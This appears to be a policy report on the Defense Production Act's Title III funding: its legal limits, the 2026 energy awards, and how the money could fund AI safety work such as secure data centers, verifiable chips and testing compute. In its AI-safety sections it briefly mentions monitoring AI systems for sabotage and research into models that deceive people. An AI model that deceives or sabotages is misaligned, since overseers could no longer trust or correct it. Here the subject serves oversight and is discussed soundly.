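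Suppose a company wants to build a $100 million factory for electrical transformers, which military bases and data centers both need. Under section 301, the government could guarantee a bank loan for the factory, covering the bank's loss if the company fails to repay it. The agency that gives the guarantee generally has to set aside only the loss it expects. If officials expected to lose 10 percent, guaranteeing the whole $100 million would use $10 million of the agency's budget.

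Section 302 lets the government lend money directly to businesses, nonprofit research corporations and providers of critical infrastructure. Loans and guarantees suit a factory that will earn enough to repay its debt, but a company qualifies only if it cannot get private credit on reasonable terms.

Section 303 offers more varied help:

- **Purchases:** the government buys the transformers, to use or to resell.
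- **Purchase commitments:** the government promises to buy future output, such as 200 transformers a year for five years. The company can show the promise to a bank when it asks for a loan.
- **Subsidies:** the government makes payments to keep domestic production of a material going when its costs are high.
- **Installed equipment:** the government buys a machine and puts it in the company's factory. It can keep the machine or later transfer it to the company.

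The section also allows support for developing production capabilities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies may provide this support as grants, loans, loan guarantees, equity investments or agreements to buy a project's output. In most of the 2026 energy awards, the government pays part of a project's cost and the recipient covers the rest.

Equity investments are new, and their legal basis is less certain. In July 2025, MP Materials, an American rare earth mining company, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which could make the department its largest shareholder. The department relied on section 303, but the Congressional Research Service points out that this section does not explicitly authorize buying shares.

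### Findings, the $50 million threshold and the waiver

Before the government can sign a contract under section 303, the President must personally make three findings in writing. *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy*, a guide by the law firm Burr & Forman, lists them. The item must be essential to the national defense, American industry must be unable to provide it in time without help, and Title III support must be the most "cost effective, expedient, and practical" way to meet the need.

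The government must also notify the House and Senate committees responsible for the Act about the shortage it plans to address. If its total support for one shortage would exceed $50 million, it needs an act of Congress. Suppose the Energy Department wanted to give $30 million to each of three transformer factories. It could pay the first after notifying the committees, but the second payment would bring the total to $60 million and require a new law. For loans and guarantees, exceeding the same threshold requires only written notice.

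However, the President can waive these requirements during a national emergency declared by him or by Congress, or if he determines that action is necessary to prevent a shortage that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that Presidents have used the section 303 waiver "with some regularity". President Biden used it in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump used it for energy in 2026.

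A President who has declared a relevant emergency can therefore spend several times the $50 million limit without asking Congress to approve the projects, if Congress has already supplied the money.

### The DPA Fund

Money in the DPA Fund generally remains available until agencies spend it, but any uncommitted balance above $750 million at the end of a fiscal year returns to the Treasury. Money that Congress added during that year doesn't count toward the cap. If the Fund held $1.5 billion in uncommitted money on September 30, and $600 million of it was new, the other $900 million would exceed the cap by $150 million, which would return to the Treasury.

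Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act's purposes since fiscal 2020, mostly in response to particular crises:

| Law | Amount |
|---|---:|
| CARES Act, 2020 (pandemic) | $1 billion |
| American Rescue Plan Act, 2021 (pandemic) | $10 billion |
| Additional Ukraine Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2022 | $600 million |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | $500 million |
| Budget reconciliation law, 2025 | $1 billion |

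The annual defense appropriations acts have provided more. Pillsbury counts much less for Title III alone, at least $4.4 billion from fiscal 2020 through 2025, probably because it leaves out most of the pandemic money.

Ordinary annual funding is small by comparison. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as nearly 100 times what Congress appropriated for 2026. That implies a 2026 appropriation of a little over $300 million, which would buy fewer than 7,000 installed H100 accelerators at the price used earlier.

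### The $30.4 billion request

The Pentagon's request was more than twice the total in the table. It included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. About $30 billion of the request depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can approve by a simple majority. Republicans had used this procedure for the 2025 law.

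Senators who control the regular defense budget disliked the plan, and in June they cast doubt on the prospects for a second defense reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that manufacturers will invest in new capacity only if they expect steady government spending, which one-time money does not provide. The committee also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the 2025 law almost a year after Congress passed it.

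The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's one-time requests into the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, shows that more than $55 billion of this was for munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile defense program and F-35 fighters. That left less than $14 billion for everything else, so the committee could not have moved even half of the $30 billion for the Defense Production Act.

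The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense spending bill 34 to 27 in June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting a committee vote in mid-November, and the $30 billion was still a request in early December.

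### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act, the House bill that would extend the DPA to 2031, would move many funding decisions from the President to other officials. The table lists the main changes in the version that the Congressional Research Service describes.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for section 303 | The President personally | A member of the Defense Production Act Committee, after consulting its executive director |
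| Findings for loans and guarantees | The President or an agency head | The agency giving the support, in coordination with other officials |
| Threshold for notifying Congress | $50 million | $100 million |
| Section 303 support above the threshold | Needs an act of Congress | Needs written notice |
| Waivers of the findings and notices | Available | Abolished |
| Uncommitted money the Fund may carry over | $750 million | $2 billion |
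| Manager of the Fund | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of the Treasury |

Abolishing the waiver would make officials justify their spending even in an emergency. But the bill would also make it easier to spend large sums when there is no emergency, because officials would no longer need an act of Congress for a large project. The officials making the findings would mostly be cabinet secretaries, whom the President can dismiss, so he would probably still have much influence over them.

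The bill would also restrict equity stakes. The government could not use the Act to acquire shares if it would end up with 15 percent or more of a company. The Fund's manager would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and officials would have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. Senators working on the separate annual defense authorization bill wanted an oversight board for such investments and regular briefings for Congress, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

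Another provision, on conflicts of interest, would bar Title III support for a company if the President, the Vice President, a member of the Defense Production Act Committee or certain relatives held at least 20 percent of any class of its shares.

### The April 2026 energy determinations

On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations under section 303, covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. The infrastructure memorandum, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), began with the energy emergency Trump had declared in January 2025. Trump made the required findings in each determination but also waived the section's ordinary requirements, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid and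 Fossil* explains. The waiver freed the Energy Department from the $50 million limit.

The determinations support powering data centers more than building them. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the coal determination links coal power to the heavy energy demands of technologies such as artificial intelligence. That link is a reason to keep power plants running, but it doesn't extend the coal determination to servers.

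The determination on large-scale infrastructure is broader. Foley & Lardner say it covers, among other things, engineering, buying and preparing sites, permits, early-stage financing, domestic manufacturing and "enabling infrastructure". The Sheridan Express, a local news blog, reported in *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026) that it included data centers. But the memorandum's subject is "Large-Scale Energy and Energy-Related Infrastructure", which easily covers a substation built for a data center but less clearly covers the data center itself, since it only consumes energy.

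In their October announcements, officials relied on the narrower determinations for the grid, gas and petroleum.

### Where the $1 billion went

A determination provides no money, so the Energy Department's projects drew on the $1 billion in the 2025 budget law, which Congress made available until September 30, 2027. According to Roll Call, Republicans on the two committees responsible for the Act did not specify in the provision how to spend the money, because further instructions might have broken the rules for reconciliation bills. But the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind.

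Half of the money went to coal. On June 4, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, officials announced support for 13 power plants and an export terminal in Oakland, California. Other energy projects followed in October:

| Date in 2026 | Project | Maximum federal funding |
|---|---|---:|
| June 4 | Upgrades at 13 coal plants | $425 million |
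| June 4 | Coal export terminal, California | $75 million |
| October 5 | Transmission line, Alaska | $150 million |
| October 16 | Transmission upgrades, Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| October 19 | Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| October 22 | Petroleum refineries | $150 million |
| | **Total** | **$892 million** |

These announcements would leave $108 million of the $1 billion. The Federation of American Scientists suggested in the spring that the MP Materials investment might already have used some of the money. The investment's full $400 million cost can't have come from this source if the energy projects are to receive their maximum amounts, because the total would be almost $1.3 billion.

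The Department of Energy's *Defense Production Act Title III Project Selections* describes 12 coal projects at the 13 plants. The largest award, $90.6 million, will help East Kentucky Power Cooperative repair two plants and let them burn natural gas as well as coal. Another $51 million will help replace a nearly 60-year-old cooling tower in West Virginia, and $27.2 million will improve wastewater handling at a plant in Indiana. The owners are due to contribute about $825 million across the 12 projects, roughly two-thirds of the total cost.

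In Alaska, the federal money would cover just over a third of the estimated $418 million cost of a new transmission line. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project to Receive Defense Production Act* (2026), the 223-mile line would give grid operators a second route for moving power between the state's main population centers and major military bases.

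### How much power will AI data centers get?

Only two of the coal projects have a stated gain in output. New turbine equipment at Flint Creek in Arkansas could add up to 18 megawatts, and repairs at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Cumberland plant could restore up to 200 megawatts of lost output. Together they could provide up to 218 megawatts, enough to run 218,000 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators at peak power, not counting cooling and other equipment. But the electricity would go into the grid, where homes and factories would use much of it.

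The transmission project in Virginia and West Virginia has the closest connection to data centers. Its full name includes "Large Load Growth", and data centers are among the largest new electricity users in many parts of the country. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project to Receive Defense* (2026), better wires and sensors would let existing lines carry another 290 megawatts. The sensors help operators see how much power a line can safely carry in current conditions.

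However, the project moves electricity and does not generate any. The extra capacity would be on Appalachian Power's system, which serves southwestern Virginia, while the state's data centers are concentrated in the north.

The Virginia project and the two coal projects with stated gains account for about $126 million, or 14 percent of the announced money. That is a generous estimate of the share that could give data centers more power in the next few years, because other customers would benefit too. The Alaska line is mainly for local communities, military bases and mining. The export terminal and refineries would add no electricity. The pipeline could eventually supply gas to power plants in the Northeast, but the award pays mostly for preparation, and the company still needs permits.

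This estimate may undervalue the coal projects. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Unleashing Beautiful Clean Coal* says the awards would save more than 14 gigawatts of coal power, though the capacities in the project descriptions add up to about 13. If the plants would otherwise have closed, keeping them open would do far more for data centers than the 218 megawatts of gains. Oklahoma Gas and Electric says its Sooner plant might have to close early without a new control system, and cites data centers as one cause of rising demand in its area.

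But some of the plants would probably have stayed open without the money. Their owners are willing to pay most of the cost of the upgrades, and rising demand gives them a good reason to keep selling electricity. The federal money may have persuaded some owners to do more work or do it sooner, and may have helped pay for repairs that others would have made anyway.

### The dispute over political projects

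Roll Call described the Act as "a piggy bank of sorts" for industrial needs, including energy projects that the Trump administration and Republican lawmakers favor. Several of the October announcements involved candidates in close elections. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced the pipeline award beside Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican in a close race, two weeks before the midterms. Wright announced the Virginia project with another Republican congressman, John McGuire.

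While campaigning for a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, Vice President JD Vance announced that the government would use the Act to expand a refinery in Tyler. The following week, the Department of Energy announced its refinery funding and said it was still selecting projects. Promising help to the Tyler refinery before the selection was finished makes it harder to believe that officials were still comparing projects on their merits, though they may have had good reasons to support it.

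Other critics object to the projects themselves. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Utility Dive that the coal awards were "a waste of taxpayer dollars". Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) questioned why the pipeline's owner needed public money after reporting record first-quarter results. This objection is relevant to section 303, which normally requires the President to find that industry can't meet the need in time without help.

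In its defense, the administration argues that affordable, reliable energy is part of national security. Wright said the pipeline would reduce the risk of blackouts, and that military commanders in Alaska had confirmed the need to expand the state's energy infrastructure. He argued that the coal terminal would add to the West Coast's limited export capacity, and his department said it would help supply allies such as Japan and South Korea.

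This defense is strongest for the Alaska line, which has a clear military purpose. It is weaker for the coal terminal, since the main benefits would go to American coal companies and foreign buyers. The 2025 law also supports the administration's case, because Congress could have restricted the money and did not, though that doesn't prove officials chose the best projects.

Political influence on Title III predates Trump. Some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of it for clean energy, and Grabow criticizes both parties. The waiver makes accusations of political influence harder to settle, because it lets a President act without showing that Title III support is the cheapest and most practical way to meet the need.

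### From finding to working capacity

The government can choose projects quickly. The Energy Department announced the coal awards 45 days after Trump issued his determinations, though the gas pipeline award took almost six months. The $1 billion had been available since July 2025, so officials did not have to wait for Congress to provide it.

The projects themselves will take years:

| Project | Expected time |
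|---|---|
| New control system at the Sooner coal plant | 2026–2028 |
| Upgrades at the Flint Creek coal plant | About 39 months |
| Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | 48 months |
| Constitution Pipeline | Developers hope to open it by 2028 |

Even so, Title III can save time. The Energy Department estimates that the work in Virginia will add capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would, mainly because it uses existing lines. Federal money may also have kept such work going. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that the department was drawing on the Act as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out.

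Title III money cannot remove every delay. New York denied the Constitution Pipeline a water-quality permit in 2016, and its owner canceled the project in 2020 and revived it in 2025. State officials opposed it again in January 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Constitution Pipeline Project with $42 Million in Defense Production* (2026) lists environmental reviews, engineering and site preparation among the work the award may cover. The award could help the company prepare a better application, but it does not oblige the state to approve the project. The developers' 2028 target, reported in Betz's *Trump administration commits up to $42M to revive stalled Northeast natural gas* (2026), therefore looks optimistic.

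A finding can also have little effect for years if the government doesn't fund it. In June 2022, Biden issued findings on several energy technologies, including transformers and other grid components. When Congress provided $500 million for the Act that August, the Energy Department used its share for heat pump manufacturing. Almost four years after Biden's finding, Trump issued another on grid equipment because transformers were still scarce.

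The Act's approaching expiry could cause a further delay. Contracts that the government signs before December 11 would survive a lapse, but announcing an award in a press release does not create a contract. If Congress does not renew the Act, officials who have not committed the refinery money by then may have to wait, even though the $1 billion remains available until September 2027.

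## What Title III could buy for AI safety

Congress wrote Title III to build up production, so a purchase fits best when it enables American industry to supply something it could not supply before. The government could make a good case for using Title III to install security equipment in a data center, but it would struggle to use it to pay safety researchers' salaries.

### What the statute's words cover

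The government can use section 303 to buy an industrial resource or a critical technology item. The Act defines industrial resources as the materials, services, processes and manufacturing equipment needed for "an efficient and modern national defense industrial base". A critical technology item is a material that uses, or derives from, a technology the President designates as essential to the national defense. If the President designated AI, almost any accelerator would qualify.

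The purchase must also create, maintain, protect, expand or restore domestic industrial capabilities essential for national defense. This is often the harder condition to meet. An office that bought 1,000 accelerators from a factory in Taiwan would own critical technology items but would not obviously have strengthened American industry.

The table ranks five possible purchases by how well they fit.

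| Purchase | Closest words in the Act | Fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers secured against theft | Equipment installed in private industrial facilities | Strong | Many owners could pay for it themselves |
| Chips with built-in verification | "Development of production capabilities" | Strong once a design exists | Most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| Computing power for testing | Purchase of an industrial resource | Fair | Renting existing machines adds no capacity |
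| Testing and monitoring tools | Critical technology item | Fair for finished products, weak for research | Many useful tools do not exist yet |
| Research staff | None that clearly covers salaries | Poor | The Act treats hiring separately |

### Security equipment and verifiable chips

A finished model can be stolen because it is a set of files. If its weights take up 2 terabytes, a spy inside the network could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. With a device that limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than 18 days, but testers could still receive the model's text answers. Other equipment keeps the weights encrypted or controls who can access the machines.

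Section 303 lets the government install equipment in private "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities" and pay to modify them. It is reasonable to call a data center an industrial facility because it provides a service that can count as an industrial resource. The word "protect" in the section's statement of purpose also supports this reading.

Chips with built-in verification would let inspectors check how owners use them. For example, each chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Other designs would record how many calculations a chip had performed, which could help officials enforce a limit on training runs.

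Paying a manufacturer to set up production of such a chip would be a traditional use of Title III. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) reports that Congress once let the government spend up to $200 million on radiation-hardened electronics, which keep working in space or near a nuclear explosion. Few commercial customers need them. AI companies also have little reason to pay extra for a chip that lets inspectors monitor them. But a production line is useful only after engineers have a working design that owners cannot easily disable.

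The Pentagon may already be able to fund some of this work without new presidential findings. In a February 2026 memorandum in the Federal Register, President Trump waived most of section 303's requirements for supply chains critical to the defense industry, such as "electronics for defense systems, including microelectronics". A verifiable chip for military computers might qualify, but one for commercial training clusters would probably need a separate determination.

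### Computing power and testing tools

Computing time can count as a service, and so as an industrial resource. But renting machines already in use only moves them from one customer to another. A purchase commitment would fit Title III better. If the government promised to rent 2,000 accelerators for three years in a data center that a company had not yet built, the company could use the promise to finance construction, which would add to the country's computing power.

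Independent testers could use the machines too, depending on the terms. Section 303 allows purchases "for Government use or resale", and a nonprofit's testing of models under a federal contract is arguably government use. If the government instead sold the nonprofit computing time, the section's rule against reselling commodities below the market price might apply, unless the President waived it.

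Testing and monitoring tools include software that asks a model thousands of questions and programs that watch an AI system for signs of sabotage. The Act's definition of materials covers "products" and "technical information", so a finished tool could qualify as a critical technology item. Baker suggested using Title III to guarantee purchases of labeled data for military and intelligence AI. A set of biology questions with expert answers, used to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, is a similar product.

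Inventing a new test is harder to fund. The Act allows support for moving emerging technologies from commercial research to defense applications. Dodge notes that President Reagan used it in the 1980s to support research into machine intelligence. The government could pay a company to turn a promising monitoring method into a tool the Army could use. It would have a weaker case for funding a five-year inquiry into why models deceive people, because nobody could say what capability the money would produce.

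H.R. 7688, a U.S. House bill, could push agencies further toward finished products. According to a summary of the bill, agencies would have to choose commercial off-the-shelf software when making purchases with money from the Fund, unless no suitable product existed.

### Why research staff fit badly

Under Title III, the government pays for capabilities that it can describe in a contract and usually inspect on delivery. Officials can count accelerators and, if a project fails, move or sell them. A researcher's salary, by contrast, pays for a year of work that may not produce a useful result, and the researcher can leave for a better-paid job.

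Title VII of the Act covers hiring. Section 703 lets agencies appoint people to carry out the Act without following the usual civil service rules, but it caps their pay. Baker put that cap at about $207,000 in 2019, when leading technology companies might pay a new computer science PhD up to $600,000. Section 710 lets the government use unpaid experts, which might attract a professor on leave but would not support a permanent team. The DPA Fund is also an uncertain source of wages, because Congress made it available for the purposes of Title III.

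Training has better support because Trump's February waiver covers "workforce training pipelines" for industrial resources and technology critical to national defense. Under the waiver, the Pentagon might pay a college to train data center security engineers. H.R. 7688 would go further and let agencies direct some aid toward hiring and keeping workers in jobs critical to defense.

Section 302 expressly allows loans to "nonprofit research corporations" for expanding capacity or developing technological processes, so a nonprofit laboratory could borrow to buy accelerators and repay the loan from testing fees. A laboratory that lives on donations might not qualify. The President must find a reasonable assurance of repayment during a declared national emergency, and at least one such emergency is nearly always in force, so research that brings in no revenue needs a grant instead.

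### Is there a shortfall?

Security equipment is the best fit, but the case for it depends on whose data center receives it. Suppose the Energy Department wanted to build a secure center where government and independent testers could study models from several developers. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $45,000 per installed H100, 1,000 H100s would cost $45 million, leaving $5 million for extra security before the project reached the $50 million threshold.

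The President would first have to find that the center was essential to the national defense. He could point out that the armed forces use commercial models and that a foreign government that stole the weights would have the same model. The administration has also treated AI hardware as a security matter. *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis' account of the semiconductor tariffs Trump imposed in January, describes AI chips as critical to many American data centers. This evidence supports a finding about chips more directly than one about testing, so the President would need to explain what the tests would protect.

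The second finding, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time, is the most disputed. The Institute for Progress makes the best argument for it, which is that the market fails to provide enough security. A developer that spent enough to stop the most capable foreign hackers might fall behind its rivals. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public, so developers buy less protection than the country needs. Independent testing has a similar problem, because a developer has little reason to build a center where outsiders look for faults in its models.

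The best reply is that being unwilling to buy something is different from being unable to make it. American companies already sell encryption devices, secure buildings and computing time. If Congress gave a testing office $50 million, contractors would compete for the work. On this view, the country lacks public money or sensible regulation, and calling that an industrial shortfall would let a President use the Act for anything he thought companies should spend more on.

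This reply is convincing for ordinary computing time and a rich developer's own data center. It is less convincing for the shared testing center, because the test under the Act is whether industry will provide the capability without Title III, and no company is likely to build a secure site for testing its competitors' models unless somebody pays. The government is often the main customer for Title III products. Officials could also cite the White House's April determination on energy infrastructure, which attributed the shortfall to "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" and treated even permitting as an industrial resource. But no court has approved so broad a reading.

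The third finding is that Title III is the most practical means. If the Fund had uncommitted money, Title III might well be the quickest way to build the testing center. Developers' own sites could be made more secure for less money. The Pentagon could require better security in its contracts, and the Institute for Progress proposes offering developers faster permits and help with energy in return for stronger protection.

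A waiver would let the President skip these findings. Trump's April determination, unlike his February one, also waived the paragraph that says what section 303 support is for. A similar waiver might overcome the objection that accelerators from Taiwan do nothing for domestic industry, though a court could question whether a President can waive the paragraph that gives him the power to provide that support.

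### The Vanderbilt proposal for a public cloud

In September 2024 Joel Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, proposed using the Act to create a government-owned cloud. He wanted to weaken the hold of a few large companies on computing power and give researchers an alternative. The plan had four legal steps:

1. The President declares accelerators essential to the national defense and cites security weaknesses at private cloud companies as a reason for a public one.
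2. He finds that persistent shortages make Title III necessary and practical, or waives the findings and the $50 million limit.
3. An agency buys the chips with money from the DPA Fund and uses a priority rating to get them sooner.
4. An executive order tells an agency to run the cloud as a pilot, perhaps by expanding the National AI Research Resource.

Dodge also asked Congress to raise the limits on Title III or exempt accelerators from them. He noted that Congress had put $588 million into the Fund for fiscal 2024. That would have bought 19,600 H100s at his top price of $30,000 each, but only about 13,000 at the installed cost of $45,000.

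The proposal's strongest argument is that Title III can be used to buy accelerators. Dodge observes that Congress added critical infrastructure to the Act in 2003, after a commission had identified computing equipment as part of that infrastructure. The argument that the purchase would serve national defense is weaker. A cloud for federal security testing could meet the Act's definition of national defense, but Dodge hoped it might grow into a service for researchers generally. If that service sold computing time cheaply, it could also conflict with the rule against reselling below the market price.

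Since he wrote, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which relies on computers that companies and federal agencies provide, has outlasted the Biden order that called for it, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation sought an organization to run a longer-term version. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The following month Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to connect the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research.

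These programs make Dodge's plan less necessary for federal testing. An office that wanted 5,000 accelerators for 13 weeks could ask to use 5 percent of a machine the size of Solstice. It would have to persuade the Energy Department to put its tests ahead of other research, but it would not need the President to determine that there is an industrial shortfall.

### How much computing power the money would buy

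Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract. The table assumes $2.50 per accelerator-hour, slightly more than the $2 in the earlier examples, and machines that run all year.

| Amount | Why this amount | Accelerator-hours | Accelerators for a year |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $10 million | Maximum for the federal AI safety institute, fiscal 2024 | 4 million | 460 |
| $50 million | Threshold for an act of Congress | 20 million | 2,280 |
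| $108 million | Left from the 2025 law after the announced energy projects | 43 million | 4,930 |
| $750 million | Uncommitted money the Fund may normally carry over | 300 million | 34,200 |

By 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 accelerators, and the largest clusters have grown since. The full $750 million would rent that many for about two months, and $50 million would rent them for four days. Title III could not pay for a government rival to the largest developers unless Congress provided far more money.

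Testing needs much less. The 5,000 accelerators for 13 weeks would cost $27.3 million, so the government could pay for one such round without reaching the threshold, but a second would take the total over it. One round would cost almost three times what Congress allowed in fiscal 2024 for the federal institute that tests AI models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain gave its equivalent body £100 million to start work in 2023.

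An office that needs machines for several years should consider buying them. At $2.50 an hour, renting one accelerator costs $21,900 a year. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, electricity for an H100 costs about $560 a year. Leaving aside staff and repairs, the $45,000 purchase would therefore pay for itself after a little over two years of constant use. Renting is better for an office that tests models only when developers finish them, since its own machines would often be idle.

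### Ordinary appropriations

Congress could fund all five purchases, including salaries, by appropriating money directly to the agencies that need it. This would avoid arguments over what counts as an industrial resource and let Congress specify what the money was for. Direct appropriations are usually slower than Title III, but Title III is faster only when Congress has already put money in the Fund. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith 2026) reported that the current stopgap law holds agencies at last year's funding levels, which leaves little room for a new testing program. For a laboratory that needs researchers as well as machines, the best arrangement would be Title III for the equipment and an annual appropriation for the staff.

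### Money that changes purpose

Because the $1 billion from 2025 is unrestricted, its use depends largely on the administration. Roll Call reports that the Energy Department's announcements say the money is for "energy-related projects deemed critical to national security". A President could spend what remains on AI testing before the September 2027 deadline, but his successor could spend later funding on something else.

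A long contract would give a testing program some protection. Section 303 allows purchase commitments of up to ten years, and a new administration would find it harder to abandon a signed contract than a plan. But federal contracts normally let the government cancel for convenience, and a testing center can fail even if its contract stays in force. Under the Act, the President must consider whether a supplier will "remain economically viable" after the help ends. A factory for verifiable chips might find other customers, but a testing center would need federal money every year.

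### Paying companies that can pay for themselves

Title III money is tiny beside what the AI industry spends. In July 2026, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a data center campus in Ohio (Smith 2026, *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease at Federally Owned Ohio Data*). That is more than 300 times the $750 million the Fund may carry over. If companies this large need better security, a public subsidy would mostly replace money they could have spent themselves.

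The government should therefore favor testers who cannot raise the money, or equipment that goes beyond what a developer would buy for its own protection. It could also keep ownership of any equipment it installs. If a developer later refused to let federal testers use a secure room, officials could at least take the equipment back.

### Safety spending that makes models more capable

Some safety spending also helps developers build stronger models. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI systems follow their users' intentions. The technique also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A test that reveals where a model fails at hacking can show its developer what to improve.

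The risk differs among the five purchases. Computing power is the easiest to divert, since an accelerator used to test models can also train them. The contract should limit the machines to testing and let officials check the records. Security equipment adds little to what a model can do, though it might make a developer more comfortable about training a dangerous one. Verification features would not make chips more powerful, but a subsidized factory could increase the total supply of accelerators. To avoid that increase, the government could pay a manufacturer to add the feature to accelerators the company already planned to make.
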